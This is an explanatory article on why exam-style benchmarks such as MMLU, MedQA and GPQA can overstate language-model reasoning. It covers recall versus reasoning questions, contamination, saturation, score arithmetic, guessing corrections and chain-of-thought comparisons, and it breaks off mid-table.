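# Why exam benchmarks can overstate how well language models reason

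## Exam benchmarks, recall and reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring method, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence models. Many of the best-known benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist of questions from exams written for people, such as university tests, medical licensing exams and graduate admissions tests. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and readers often take a high score as a sign that the model reasons well. But many exam questions test only factual recall, and a model trained on much of the public internet has stored many facts. It can score highly overall by answering these questions correctly, while doing much worse on questions that require reasoning.

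### How an exam becomes a benchmark

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which became the model for later exam benchmarks. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use in admissions. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options, one of which is correct.

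To test a model, the researchers gave it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and then the question, followed by the word "Answer". A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, so they compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the model's choice. This method lets them score answers without a human judge. The overall score is the percentage of right answers across the benchmark, and blind guessing earns about 25%.

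Researchers borrowed exams mostly for practical reasons. Models had reached roughly human level on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two earlier collections of language tasks, within about a year of each one's release, and the field needed something harder. Exams cover material that people have to study to learn, and they come with an answer key. Free writing might have made a richer test, but there was no standard way to mark it. Exams also seem to provide human scores to compare models against. Candidates at the 95th percentile get around 87% on the US medical licensing exam, for example. Hendrycks and colleagues used figures like this, and educated guesses where they had none, to estimate expert-level accuracy on MMLU at 89.8%. They intended the benchmark to test both world knowledge and problem solving, and the headline score combines the two.

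*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) did the same for medicine with MedQA, a set of 61,097 questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. GPQA, by David Rein and colleagues, is a smaller set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with a doctorate in the field, or working towards one, scored 65%, while skilled outsiders scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Most leaderboards use GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong, though researchers disagree about how far it tests reasoning rather than specialist knowledge.

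Under MMLU's original procedure, the model answers directly, without writing out any reasoning first. Testers now often ask the model to write out its reasoning, also called chain of thought, before it answers. For its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, Vals AI tells each model to reason step by step and end with a fixed sentence that gives the letter of its answer. A program then searches the output for that sentence, and the reasoning earns no marks.

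### Recall questions and reasoning questions

One question in MMLU's section on logical fallacies asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The options are appeal to ignorance (the correct answer), double negative, equivocation and burden of proof. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that someone who has never met the term can hardly derive it from the question. They might still guess it by connecting ignorance with missing evidence. This is a recall question because the answer is a stored fact, definition or association that can be retrieved without any intermediate step.

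One item from LogiQA, a benchmark of logic problems, is a reasoning question, meaning that a test-taker can answer it only by combining, comparing, calculating or judging which rule applies. In the item, a report finds that a special education programme for children aged three to five improves their chances at school, and someone concludes that a similar programme for all children would do the same. The test-taker must choose the option that best shows the flaw in this argument. The wrong options are that children's abilities keep changing at that age, that a national programme would need public money, and that many parents hold a mistaken belief about early schooling. The right option is that the investigators did not know that many of the children had already received some other education. Recalling a definition would not be enough to answer this, because the test-taker has to notice that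 the conclusion assumes the programme caused the improvement, and then try the options until one supplies a rival cause.

Nwadike and colleagues say that neither memory nor association is enough to answer the preschool item, but they did not test this. A model could also choose the right option because it is the only one that mentions the people who ran the study. A question's wording is therefore weak evidence of how a given model arrives at the answer.

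The first MMLU results showed that a model can recall a fact but fail to use it. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, could spell out the acronym that schoolchildren learn for the order of arithmetic operations, but it gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish three ways of getting to a right answer. Memorisation means reproducing a sequence of text from training almost word for word, and it fails once the wording changes much. Comprehension, which they use in an unusual sense, means having learned which things go together, and it still works when the question is paraphrased. In their example, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a model can choose "populated areas" over the desert and the roadblock by word association, without a chain of steps. A recall question is one that a model can answer by memorisation or comprehension.

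They describe reasoning as a search, written as a chain of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, where x is the question. Each state determines the next operation, and the chain stops at the first state that passes a test for having reached the goal. Both the steps and their number therefore depend on the intermediate results. A language model does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each piece of text it produces, and a long search can need more than that. Written reasoning lets the model put down a partial result and continue from it for as many steps as the problem takes. Comparing a model's answers with and without written reasoning is therefore one way to find out whether a question needs reasoning. But the written steps don't always show how the model reached its answer. In some experiments that Nwadike and colleagues review, researchers cut the steps short or put errors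 into them, and the answer stayed the same.

Auditors of exam questions often use Bloom's taxonomy, an older scale with more levels. The American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and a group of university examiners published it in 1956 to classify what teachers want students to be able to do. The revised version of 2001 has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. "Remember" is recall, and "understand" can be either recall or reasoning. Reasoning questions generally belong at "apply" or above, where the student has to do something with the knowledge. A question's level also depends on what the class has already covered. A problem that asks students to apply a rule tests memory instead if the teacher solved the same problem in class last week.

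### Recall of a fact and contamination

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It is easy to confuse with recall, since both draw on memory. A model that learned the phrase "appeal to ignorance" from logic textbooks can answer an MMLU question about it by recalling a fact, which is what the question is meant to test, and should manage a reworded version too. If the model instead saw that question with its answer key during training, it may have learned only that the wording goes with the letter A. Both correct answers count equally toward the headline score. When a reasoning question is contaminated, it becomes a recall question for that model.

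A model can rely on something like recall even when the exact question has not leaked. Nwadike and colleagues imagine a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. A fourth may still take several steps of real work, but after ten thousand such problems, the next one can be closer to muscle memory. They present this as an intuition, but it is a problem for any audit that sorts questions by reading them, because nobody outside the developer has a list of what the model has seen.

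### What a pass means for a person and for a model

Even without contamination, the same exam score means different things for a person and for a model, largely because people have limited memories. Jin and colleagues gathered 18 English textbooks that medical students use for the US licensing exam, which together run to about 12.7 million words and word fragments. No student can memorize all of that, and the exam can test only a sample of it. A candidate who gets a few hundred sampled facts right has almost certainly spent years studying the subject, and in those years has also examined patients and watched senior doctors make decisions. Examiners can therefore treat recall as a sign of wider competence that the exam doesn't test directly, because people gain both through the same training. A language model learns facts from large amounts of text and can recall them without having that wider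 competence. It may well have both, but the exam can't show whether it does.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 and advertised a bar exam result reportedly in the 90th percentile, the AI Snake Oil newsletter post *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* objected that OpenAI might have tested on its training data, and that human benchmarks were meaningless for bots anyway. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) makes a milder claim. Passing an exam at the end of medical school often implies that a person has a certain level of training, but a model's good result need not translate into the same real-world expertise. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that human tests are validated on a defined human population and that scores can lose their meaning outside it, much as a pulse monitor may show a number for a robot that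 has no pulse.

The robot example fits personality tests better than exams. A licensing question has the same right answer for a person and a model, and a model that picks it has at least shown that it can answer that question, so calling its score "meaningless" is too strong. But we can't infer from a model's mark, as we would from a person's, that it would be a competent doctor. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* applies to both people and models the principle from educational assessment that a score matters only for the inferences someone can draw from it.

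It is hard to infer reasoning from a correct answer because the same question may require reasoning from one test-taker and only recall from another. Jin and colleagues give the example of a 57-year-old man with weakness on his right side, a wasted forearm with poor reflexes, and a stiff leg. The candidate has to choose what is most likely associated with the cause. A student works from the signs to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement, and then to a mutation in the gene SOD1, which occurs in some inherited cases. An experienced neurologist may recognise the whole pattern at once. A model trained on many texts that mention those signs and that gene together may only need to recall the association.

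The mix of question types explains at most part of the difference in scores between the three medical exams that Jin and colleagues studied. They took 100 questions from each exam and checked whether each asked for a single piece of knowledge or described a patient. Patient cases made up 98% of the American sample, 25% of the mainland Chinese one and 31% of the Taiwanese one. The best systems they tried in 2020 scored 36.7% on the American questions, 70.1% on the mainland Chinese ones and only 42.0% on the Taiwanese ones, even though the Taiwanese sample had nearly as many single-fact questions as the mainland Chinese one. Two other differences may also have affected the scores. The mainland Chinese set had more than twice as many training questions as either of the others, and the researchers machine-translated the Taiwanese questions before testing.

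### Exam benchmarks near their ceiling

By late 2026, the best models have little room left to improve on the classic exam benchmarks. Vals AI reports top scores of 96.52% in its *MedQA* table and 95.45% in its GPQA Diamond table, and no longer runs either benchmark on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a model at 96.3%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models meet or exceed the human baseline on MMLU, and the top 15 all score 87% or more on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question.

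Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top models apart and their scores are near the highest that any model has reached. Their index of saturation is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the statistical error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher. The Vals AI scores for GPQA Diamond give an index of about 0.97 under the default settings, which raise it by treating the 198 questions as if there were only 14. Counting all 198 in full lowers the index to about 0.64. Under either setting, the three-question gap between first and fifth place is too small to rank the models.

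A benchmark can be saturated, with models' scores close to the maximum, and still be a good test. Akhtar and colleagues stress that if a benchmark is valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task. But mastering an exam benchmark may not show that models reason well, because the task may have been mostly recall.

Better evidence of reasoning now comes from outside exam benchmarks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares obsolete the old style of benchmark, which used text-only questions that were easy to mark and that experts could solve in a few hours. The replacements it proposes include open problems in mathematics, which have no known answer for a model to recall. Models have since had striking success with such problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes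 problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. The formalisation was in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The paper's own experiment used elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they solved only 85.8% of the groups without an error over repeated attempts. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

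Nobody needs an exam to find out whether language models can reason at all, but developers still report exam scores. Someone who reads that a model got 90% on a licensing exam has only that number to go on. What can it show about how well the model answers questions when recall isn't enough?

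## How the mix of questions sets the headline score

Suppose an exam has 100 questions, of which 67 need only recall and 33 need reasoning. A model gets 95% of the recall questions right and 60% of the reasoning questions. Recall then contributes about 63.7 points and reasoning 19.8, for a headline score of about 83.5%. Using that score to estimate the model's accuracy on reasoning questions would overstate it by about 23.5 points.

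The headline score is a weighted average of the two accuracies:

S = r × A(recall) + (1 − r) × A(reasoning)

Here S is the headline score, r is the recall share (the fraction of questions that need only recall), and each A is the model's accuracy on that type of question. Subtracting A(reasoning) from both sides gives the overstatement:

S − A(reasoning) = r × (A(recall) − A(reasoning))

In the example, the overstatement is the share of recall questions (0.67) times the gap between the model's accuracy on recall and reasoning questions (35 points). Because these multiply, a large overstatement requires both many recall questions and a model that is much more accurate on them. If only 10% of the questions were recall questions, the same model would score 63.5%, just 3.5 points above its accuracy on reasoning questions.

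A recall share of 0.67 is realistic. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classed only 32.8% of the questions in eleven biomedical benchmarks as reasoning-heavy. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that recall was enough for 61.1% of the questions in three Korean ones. The 35-point gap is an illustration, and real gaps can be much smaller. One medical model that Thapa and colleagues tested got 56.9% on knowledge questions and 44.8% on reasoning questions. At the same recall share, its headline score would overstate its reasoning score by about 8 points.

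The headline score can also understate a model's reasoning, even when most of the questions test recall. A model with 60% on recall and 90% on reasoning would score 69.9%, about 20 points below its reasoning accuracy. A small model with good training in mathematics might show a similar pattern, since it has less room to store facts. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this. Models with only three or four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, already had competitive reasoning scores, while knowledge scores rose more steadily with size.

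### What a reader can work out from the score alone

A reader who has only S and an estimate of r can't recover the accuracy on reasoning questions, but can work out how low it could be. In the worst case the model got every recall question right, so all its mistakes fell on reasoning questions. A score of 90% on the 100-question exam means ten mistakes. If all ten are among the 33 reasoning questions, the model got 23 of those right, or about 70%. With a score of 80% it could have got as few as 13 right, or about 39%. In general:

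lowest possible A(reasoning) = (S − r) / (1 − r)

When the score is no higher than the recall share, the minimum is zero.

| Headline score | Minimum if r = 0.50 | Minimum if r = 0.67 | Minimum if r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 9% | 0% |
| 80% | 60% | 39% | 0% |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 96% | 92% | 88% | 80% |

Social scientists have long had the same problem with voting data. A district's records might show what share of voters belong to a group and what share of all voters chose a party, but not how the group voted. According to *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026), Duncan and Davis published limits on the group's vote share in 1953 that need no assumptions about how people behave. But the resulting range is often wide, according to *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025). For every score in the table, the highest possible accuracy on reasoning questions is 100%.

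*Monotone Ecological Inference* narrows such ranges by assuming the direction of a relationship but not its size. A reader of exam scores could assume that the model does at least as well on recall questions as on reasoning questions. Under that assumption, its reasoning accuracy can't be higher than its headline score, and a score of 90% at r = 0.67 implies a reasoning accuracy between 70% and 90%. But the assumption excludes the possibility that the model does better on reasoning questions, so it needs to be supported by evidence about that model.

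The last row of the table matters for the newest models, which score in the mid-90s on several exam benchmarks. A model that scores 96% must have answered most of the reasoning questions correctly, even on an exam where four questions in five need only recall. It could still have got those answers through contamination or cues in the options, which this calculation doesn't account for. The minimum also depends on the estimate of r. At a score of 90%, it drops from 75% to 60% if the true recall share is 0.75 rather than 0.60.

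### When the mix decides which model ranks higher

Suppose Model X gets 95% on recall questions and 50% on reasoning questions, while Model Y gets 85% and 70%. On an exam where 70% of the questions test recall and the rest test reasoning, Model X scores 81.5% and Model Y scores 80.5%. A buyer who needs a model for reasoning and relies on the headline score will choose Model X, even though Model Y scores 20 points higher on reasoning questions.

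Model X's lead is 10r − 20(1 − r) points, where r is the share of recall questions, so the models tie when r is two thirds. If the examiners replaced enough recall questions with reasoning questions to lower r to 0.6, Model Y would lead 79% to 77%. Changing the mix can reverse the ranking only when each model is better at one type of question.

How often this happens among real models is less clear. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 downloadable models' answers to MMLU. They compared questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) with the rest, assuming that STEM questions generally need more reasoning. The headline score mostly reflects the non-STEM questions, which make up 77.55% of the test. Of the 50 models with the highest headline scores, only 39 were also in the top 50 on STEM questions.

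Much of that 22% loss is probably noise, because the STEM questions make up a much shorter test. When Paquin and Jain ranked the models on random sets of questions of the same length, 14.4% of the top 50 still dropped out. The two abilities were also very closely related, with an estimated correlation of 0.965. And STEM is a rough stand-in for reasoning. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that college biology takes a lot of recall and that formal logic, which MMLU puts outside STEM, takes inference.

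Other researchers have varied the mix directly. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used several ways of sampling questions and found that a model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points on average in English and 4.95 in Korean, which was enough to reverse the order of some pairs of models. *BenchScope* (2026) applied 10,000 sets of random weights to a ranking based on six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of trials, though this fell to 19% when the weights stayed closer to equal. By contrast, *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) looked at three filtered subsets of coding benchmarks and could not establish any reversal, although the scores and the gaps between them did change. I would therefore not be surprised

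 if a different mix reversed two models a point or two apart, but these shifts look too small to overturn most leads of ten points.

### How a score can rise without better reasoning

If a fraction r of the questions test recall and the rest test reasoning, each extra point of accuracy on recall questions adds r points to the headline score, and each extra point on reasoning questions adds 1 − r. At r = 0.67, a model with 80% on recall and 60% on reasoning scores 73.4%. If its successor reaches 95% on recall with no improvement on reasoning, the headline score rises by about 10 points to 83.5%. The same 15-point improvement on reasoning instead would have added only about 5.

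Some evidence suggests that models do improve unevenly in this way. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* compared models within families and found that larger ones improved more reliably on knowledge than on reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that newer generations of a model often score higher on factual knowledge than older ones. Some score lower, though, and some of those declines probably occur because the newer models refuse to answer more often. Neither result shows that recall caused the rise in any particular exam score. To show that, a developer would have to publish both models' accuracy on each type of question.

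Guessing raises the headline too. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated medical exams with a simple model in which a candidate either answers from knowledge or guesses blindly:

p = k + (1 − k) / n

Here p is the chance of a right answer, k is the chance of answering correctly without guessing, and n is the number of options. Solving for k gives (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n). With four options, the 60% accuracy on reasoning questions in the opening example corresponds to a k of 46.7%, and lucky guesses account for the other 13.3 points. On recall questions, where the model rarely needs to guess, the 95% falls only to 93.3%. Without guessing, the headline score would be 77.9% instead of 83.5%. Guessing also narrows the gap between the two types of question from 46.7 points to 35.

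Examiners make the same correction by taking off a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) gives the formula as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. With 60 right and 40 wrong on a four-option test, the corrected score is again 46.7. If nobody leaves a question blank, the correction spreads the scores out without changing anyone's rank. It is more useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, since blind guessing earns 25% on MMLU and 10% on MMLU-Pro. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding audiovisual art, applies the correction question by question for this reason.

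The corrected figure is not the score the model would get if it had to write its answers without seeing any options. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974), Lord called the idea that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Frary gives the example of someone who rules out one wrong option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. On average, this person gets five right and ten wrong, and keeps 1⅔ points after the correction without knowing any of the answers. The correction can also make a score too low. A model that has learned something false may choose the same wrong option every time, and the correction then subtracts points for lucky guesses that never happened.

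### Reasoning questions also need facts

Even a perfect measurement of A(reasoning) would not isolate reasoning. The medical student who works out a case of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, for example, has to know which signs the disease causes and which gene is involved. A rough model of such a question has two factors:

P(correct) ≈ P(knows the facts) × P(reasons correctly, given the facts)

Suppose a question needs three facts, and the model has a 90% chance of knowing each. If these chances are independent, the model knows all three facts 73% of the time. If it then reasons correctly in 80% of those cases, it gets 58% of such questions right. Missing facts cause more of the failures than bad reasoning does, though a reader might take the 58% as a sign of poor reasoning. If the model's chance of knowing each fact rose to 97%, its accuracy would rise to 73% with no change in its reasoning.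 Better recall can therefore raise both parts of the headline score.

These numbers assume that the facts are independent. In practice, a model that knows one fact about a rare disease is more likely to know the next. If it always knew either all three or none, it would know all three 90% of the time and get 72% of the questions right. Blind guessing among four options on the failed questions would also raise the score, from 58% to 69%.

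Multiplying makes sense because every step has to succeed. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) writes the chance of completing a chain as the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If the abilities added up instead, excellent knowledge could make up for weak reasoning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two ideas on 1,040 planning problems in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. The version that multiplied two abilities predicted held-out answers better than the version that added them, which did little better than assuming a single ability. Both abilities were kinds of planning, however, so the result supports multiplication in general more than it supports this particular split between facts and reasoning.

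Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, come closer to testing the split. They wrote 967 questions that each take four steps. One asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where that number is how many different three-person committees seven people can form. The model has to identify the author as Bernard Shaw and his home country as Ireland, calculate that there are 35 possible committees, and then choose Fine Gael from four parties. They also asked each step separately, supplying the correct answers to the earlier steps. The table compares the models' actual accuracy on the whole questions with the accuracy predicted by multiplying the four step accuracies.

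| Model | How it answered | Product of the four steps | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Direct answer | 41.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Written reasoning | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct answer | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Written reasoning | 67.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Direct answer | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Written reasoning | 65.4% | 72.6% |

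The predictions are all within 8 points, but this is partly luck, because two errors partly cancel out. Actual accuracy is raised by guesses and shortcuts, which let a model choose the right party after getting a step wrong, and lowered by difficulty in putting the steps together. Gu and colleagues found evidence of that difficulty in questions where a model had answered all four steps correctly when asked them separately. Multiplying the step accuracies gives a prediction of 100% for these questions, but models that answered directly got only about 60%. Written reasoning helped most on these questions, by 21.9 points, and hardly at all when the model had got three of the steps wrong.

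*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty with just two facts. The researchers asked questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and kept only those for which the model had correctly answered a separate question about each fact. Without written reasoning, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models the paper highlights got 37% to 64% right. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt, with invented names so that memory couldn't help, the same models got 100%. The chance of reasoning correctly "given the facts" therefore depends on whether the model has the facts in front of it or must retrieve them from memory. Written reasoning can help because once the model has written down the director's name, it has that fact in front of it.

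## MMLU, answered with and without written reasoning

A language model can take the same exam twice, once giving only the letter of each answer and once writing out its reasoning first. Its stored knowledge is the same both times, so if writing out the reasoning doesn't raise accuracy on a question, the question may need little reasoning. A researcher could then sort a benchmark's questions by how much reasoning they seem to need, without anyone having to read and judge them.

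With older models, researchers make this comparison by changing the prompt, for example from "think step by step" to "only write the answer". Many newer models have a built-in setting for reasoning instead. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) turned reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 by giving them a reasoning budget of zero, and set GPT-5 to "minimal" effort, at which it writes little or no reasoning.

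### Where written reasoning helped in 2024

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) first reviews results published by others. Of 4,642 papers from three conferences, 110 compared written reasoning with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. Written reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with written reasoning and 56.1% without it.

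They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They also checked where in each output the answer began, to make sure that the direct answers had no written reasoning before them.

| Type of task | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
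| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" means inference in everyday language, as in a murder mystery. The knowledge group contains MMLU, MMLU-Pro and two sets of school science questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 83.4% to 87.5% on MMLU, and from 55.0% to 72.1% on MMLU-Pro, when it wrote out its reasoning.

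Sprague and colleagues wanted to know which questions produced these gains. Subject labels were too coarse, since business was among the MMLU-Pro subjects that gained most, largely because many business questions involve calculation. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier on the words in each question and in the model's written reasoning, to predict when the reasoning would turn a wrong answer into a right one. From the classifier, they found that the equals sign was the useful signal, and a rule based on that sign alone predicted just as well. They used the sign as a marker of mathematical questions because it usually means that the question or its solution contains an equation.

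Their best-known finding is that as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the response. That figure is near the top of a wide range. The share was 94% for the larger Llama 3.1 model, 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for the older Llama 2, with a median of about 62% across the 14 models. On MMLU-Pro the share varied less between models, and the median was about 89%.

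However, only about a tenth of MMLU questions had an equals sign, so even 58% of the gain is a disproportionate share. For GPT-4o, these questions supplied 2.4 of the 4.2 points gained. Accuracy therefore rose by about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and about 2 points on the rest.

The marker has some weaknesses. It depends partly on what the model writes, so the same question can count as mathematical for one model and not for another. It also misses logic problems that nobody would solve with an equation. And Sprague and colleagues found it using some of the MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions that they later analysed.

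### Questions that need reasoning but show no gain

A model can do some reasoning internally before it produces the first word of its answer, so the roughly nine tenths of MMLU questions that gained so little from written reasoning may not all be recall. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 62.2% right and GPT-4o 58.8% without writing any steps. These problems usually take several steps, and the answers are numbers that the model must supply itself, so lucky guesses can't explain much of these scores.

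Memorised answers might explain the two models' scores on GSM8K when they answered directly. Sprague and colleagues also tested them on GSM8K-Hard, which uses the same problems with larger numbers, and their direct-answer accuracy fell to 32.3% and 26.0%. Some of that drop could come from contamination of the original problems, but larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder. Still, a model could hardly get a quarter or more of the altered problems right by recall alone.

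The logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, is a clearer counterexample to the idea that questions test recall if written reasoning doesn't raise scores on them. Some of its questions ask test-takers to find the flaw in an argument, much like the LogiQA item about preschool programmes. The 14 models averaged about 66% with direct answers and about 65% with written reasoning. Half of them scored higher with written reasoning and half scored lower.

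Another experiment by Sprague and colleagues helps explain this. They had models write a short computer program as a plan for solving each GSM8K problem, then varied how the plan was carried out. The larger Llama 3.1 model scored 39.1% when it answered directly, 42.2% when it wrote the plan and then answered immediately, and 94.7% when it worked through the plan in writing, about the same as when a computer ran the program. Almost all of the gain came from carrying out the steps. A test-taker who has to judge which rule applies, or which option undermines an argument, may have few steps to carry out.

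A question can also be too hard for written reasoning to help. On GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, all 14 models scored between 18% and 28% both with and without written reasoning, and blind guessing would score 25%. The lack of a gain is therefore no evidence of whether the questions test recall.

### Recall questions that show a gain

A gain from written reasoning doesn't prove that a question needs reasoning, either. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions each. One was SimpleQA-Verified, in which 903 questions are labeled as taking a single step. The other was a sample from EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with different names. The models had no options to choose from and could not search the web.

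The researchers drew up to 100 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers was right, for different values of k. This measures whether a model can produce a fact at all, not only whether it does so in a single attempt. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Reasoning didn't clearly help more on questions labelled as complex, but there were too few of them to rule out a difference.

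To find out why, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from putting the model in its reasoning mode. Even meaningless text gives the model more computation before it answers. Ordinary reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9%, which suggests that filler can supply most of the gain on a single attempt, but filler fell further behind ordinary reasoning when the model had many attempts.

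The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned in its reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then gave the model this list with reasoning switched off, and it did better than with filler of the same length. With reasoning off, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it got the name right after seeing its own list of the first nine. On EntityQuestions, such a list worked as well as full reasoning and took far less text.

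Finding the tenth king involves counting, so answering that question may not be pure recall. Another of their questions, the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, involves nothing to work out. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, after meaningless filler.

Recalling related facts can also hurt accuracy when some of those facts are wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact the researchers could check in the reasoning was right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when they compared different attempts at the same question. An average gain near zero can therefore mean that written reasoning helped on some questions and hurt on others.

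Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer further evidence that written reasoning helps models retrieve what they have stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage from the article. Among facts that a model had stored but could not reliably recall when asked directly, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% in the models trained to reason. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts that the model had not stored. If the models had mostly been deducing the answers, whether a fact was stored should have mattered less, though it would still have mattered somewhat, because a model that lacks one fact often lacks the related facts needed to deduce it.

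This help with recall may be smaller on MMLU, which lists the right answer among the options. Calderon and colleagues found that most models had more trouble with a fact when the question reversed the order in which Wikipedia presented it, but the reversed questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice. A model that only has to recognise an answer may gain less from thinking about related facts first, though neither team tested this on MMLU.

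The effect also varies widely between models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning on factual questions. Reasoning helped in 18 pairs, and the average gain was 2.3 points, with results ranging from a loss of 11 to a gain of 17. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), results on an earlier benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, showed that reasoning often helps little or not at all on simple factual questions.

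Some of this variation comes from changes in how often a model declines to answer. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 declined 75% of the questions in one factual benchmark that *Test-Time Scaling* used. Exam benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because the model has to pick a letter.

An average gain of 2.3 points on factual questions is close to the 2 points that GPT-4o gained on MMLU questions without an equals sign. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ. Still, better recall could explain a gain that small, but it is unlikely to explain the 23-point gain on questions with an equals sign.

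### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

Written reasoning can now raise accuracy on MMLU-Pro much more than it did in 2024. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. In one setup, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 84.2%, about twice GPT-4o's gain of 17 points. One model wrote the reasoning, and either the same model or a different one then used it to choose the answer. When the models were different, part of the gain may have come from a stronger model's help.

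Another of their setups allows a comparison across three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard | 25.2% | 74.2% | 49.0 | 66% |
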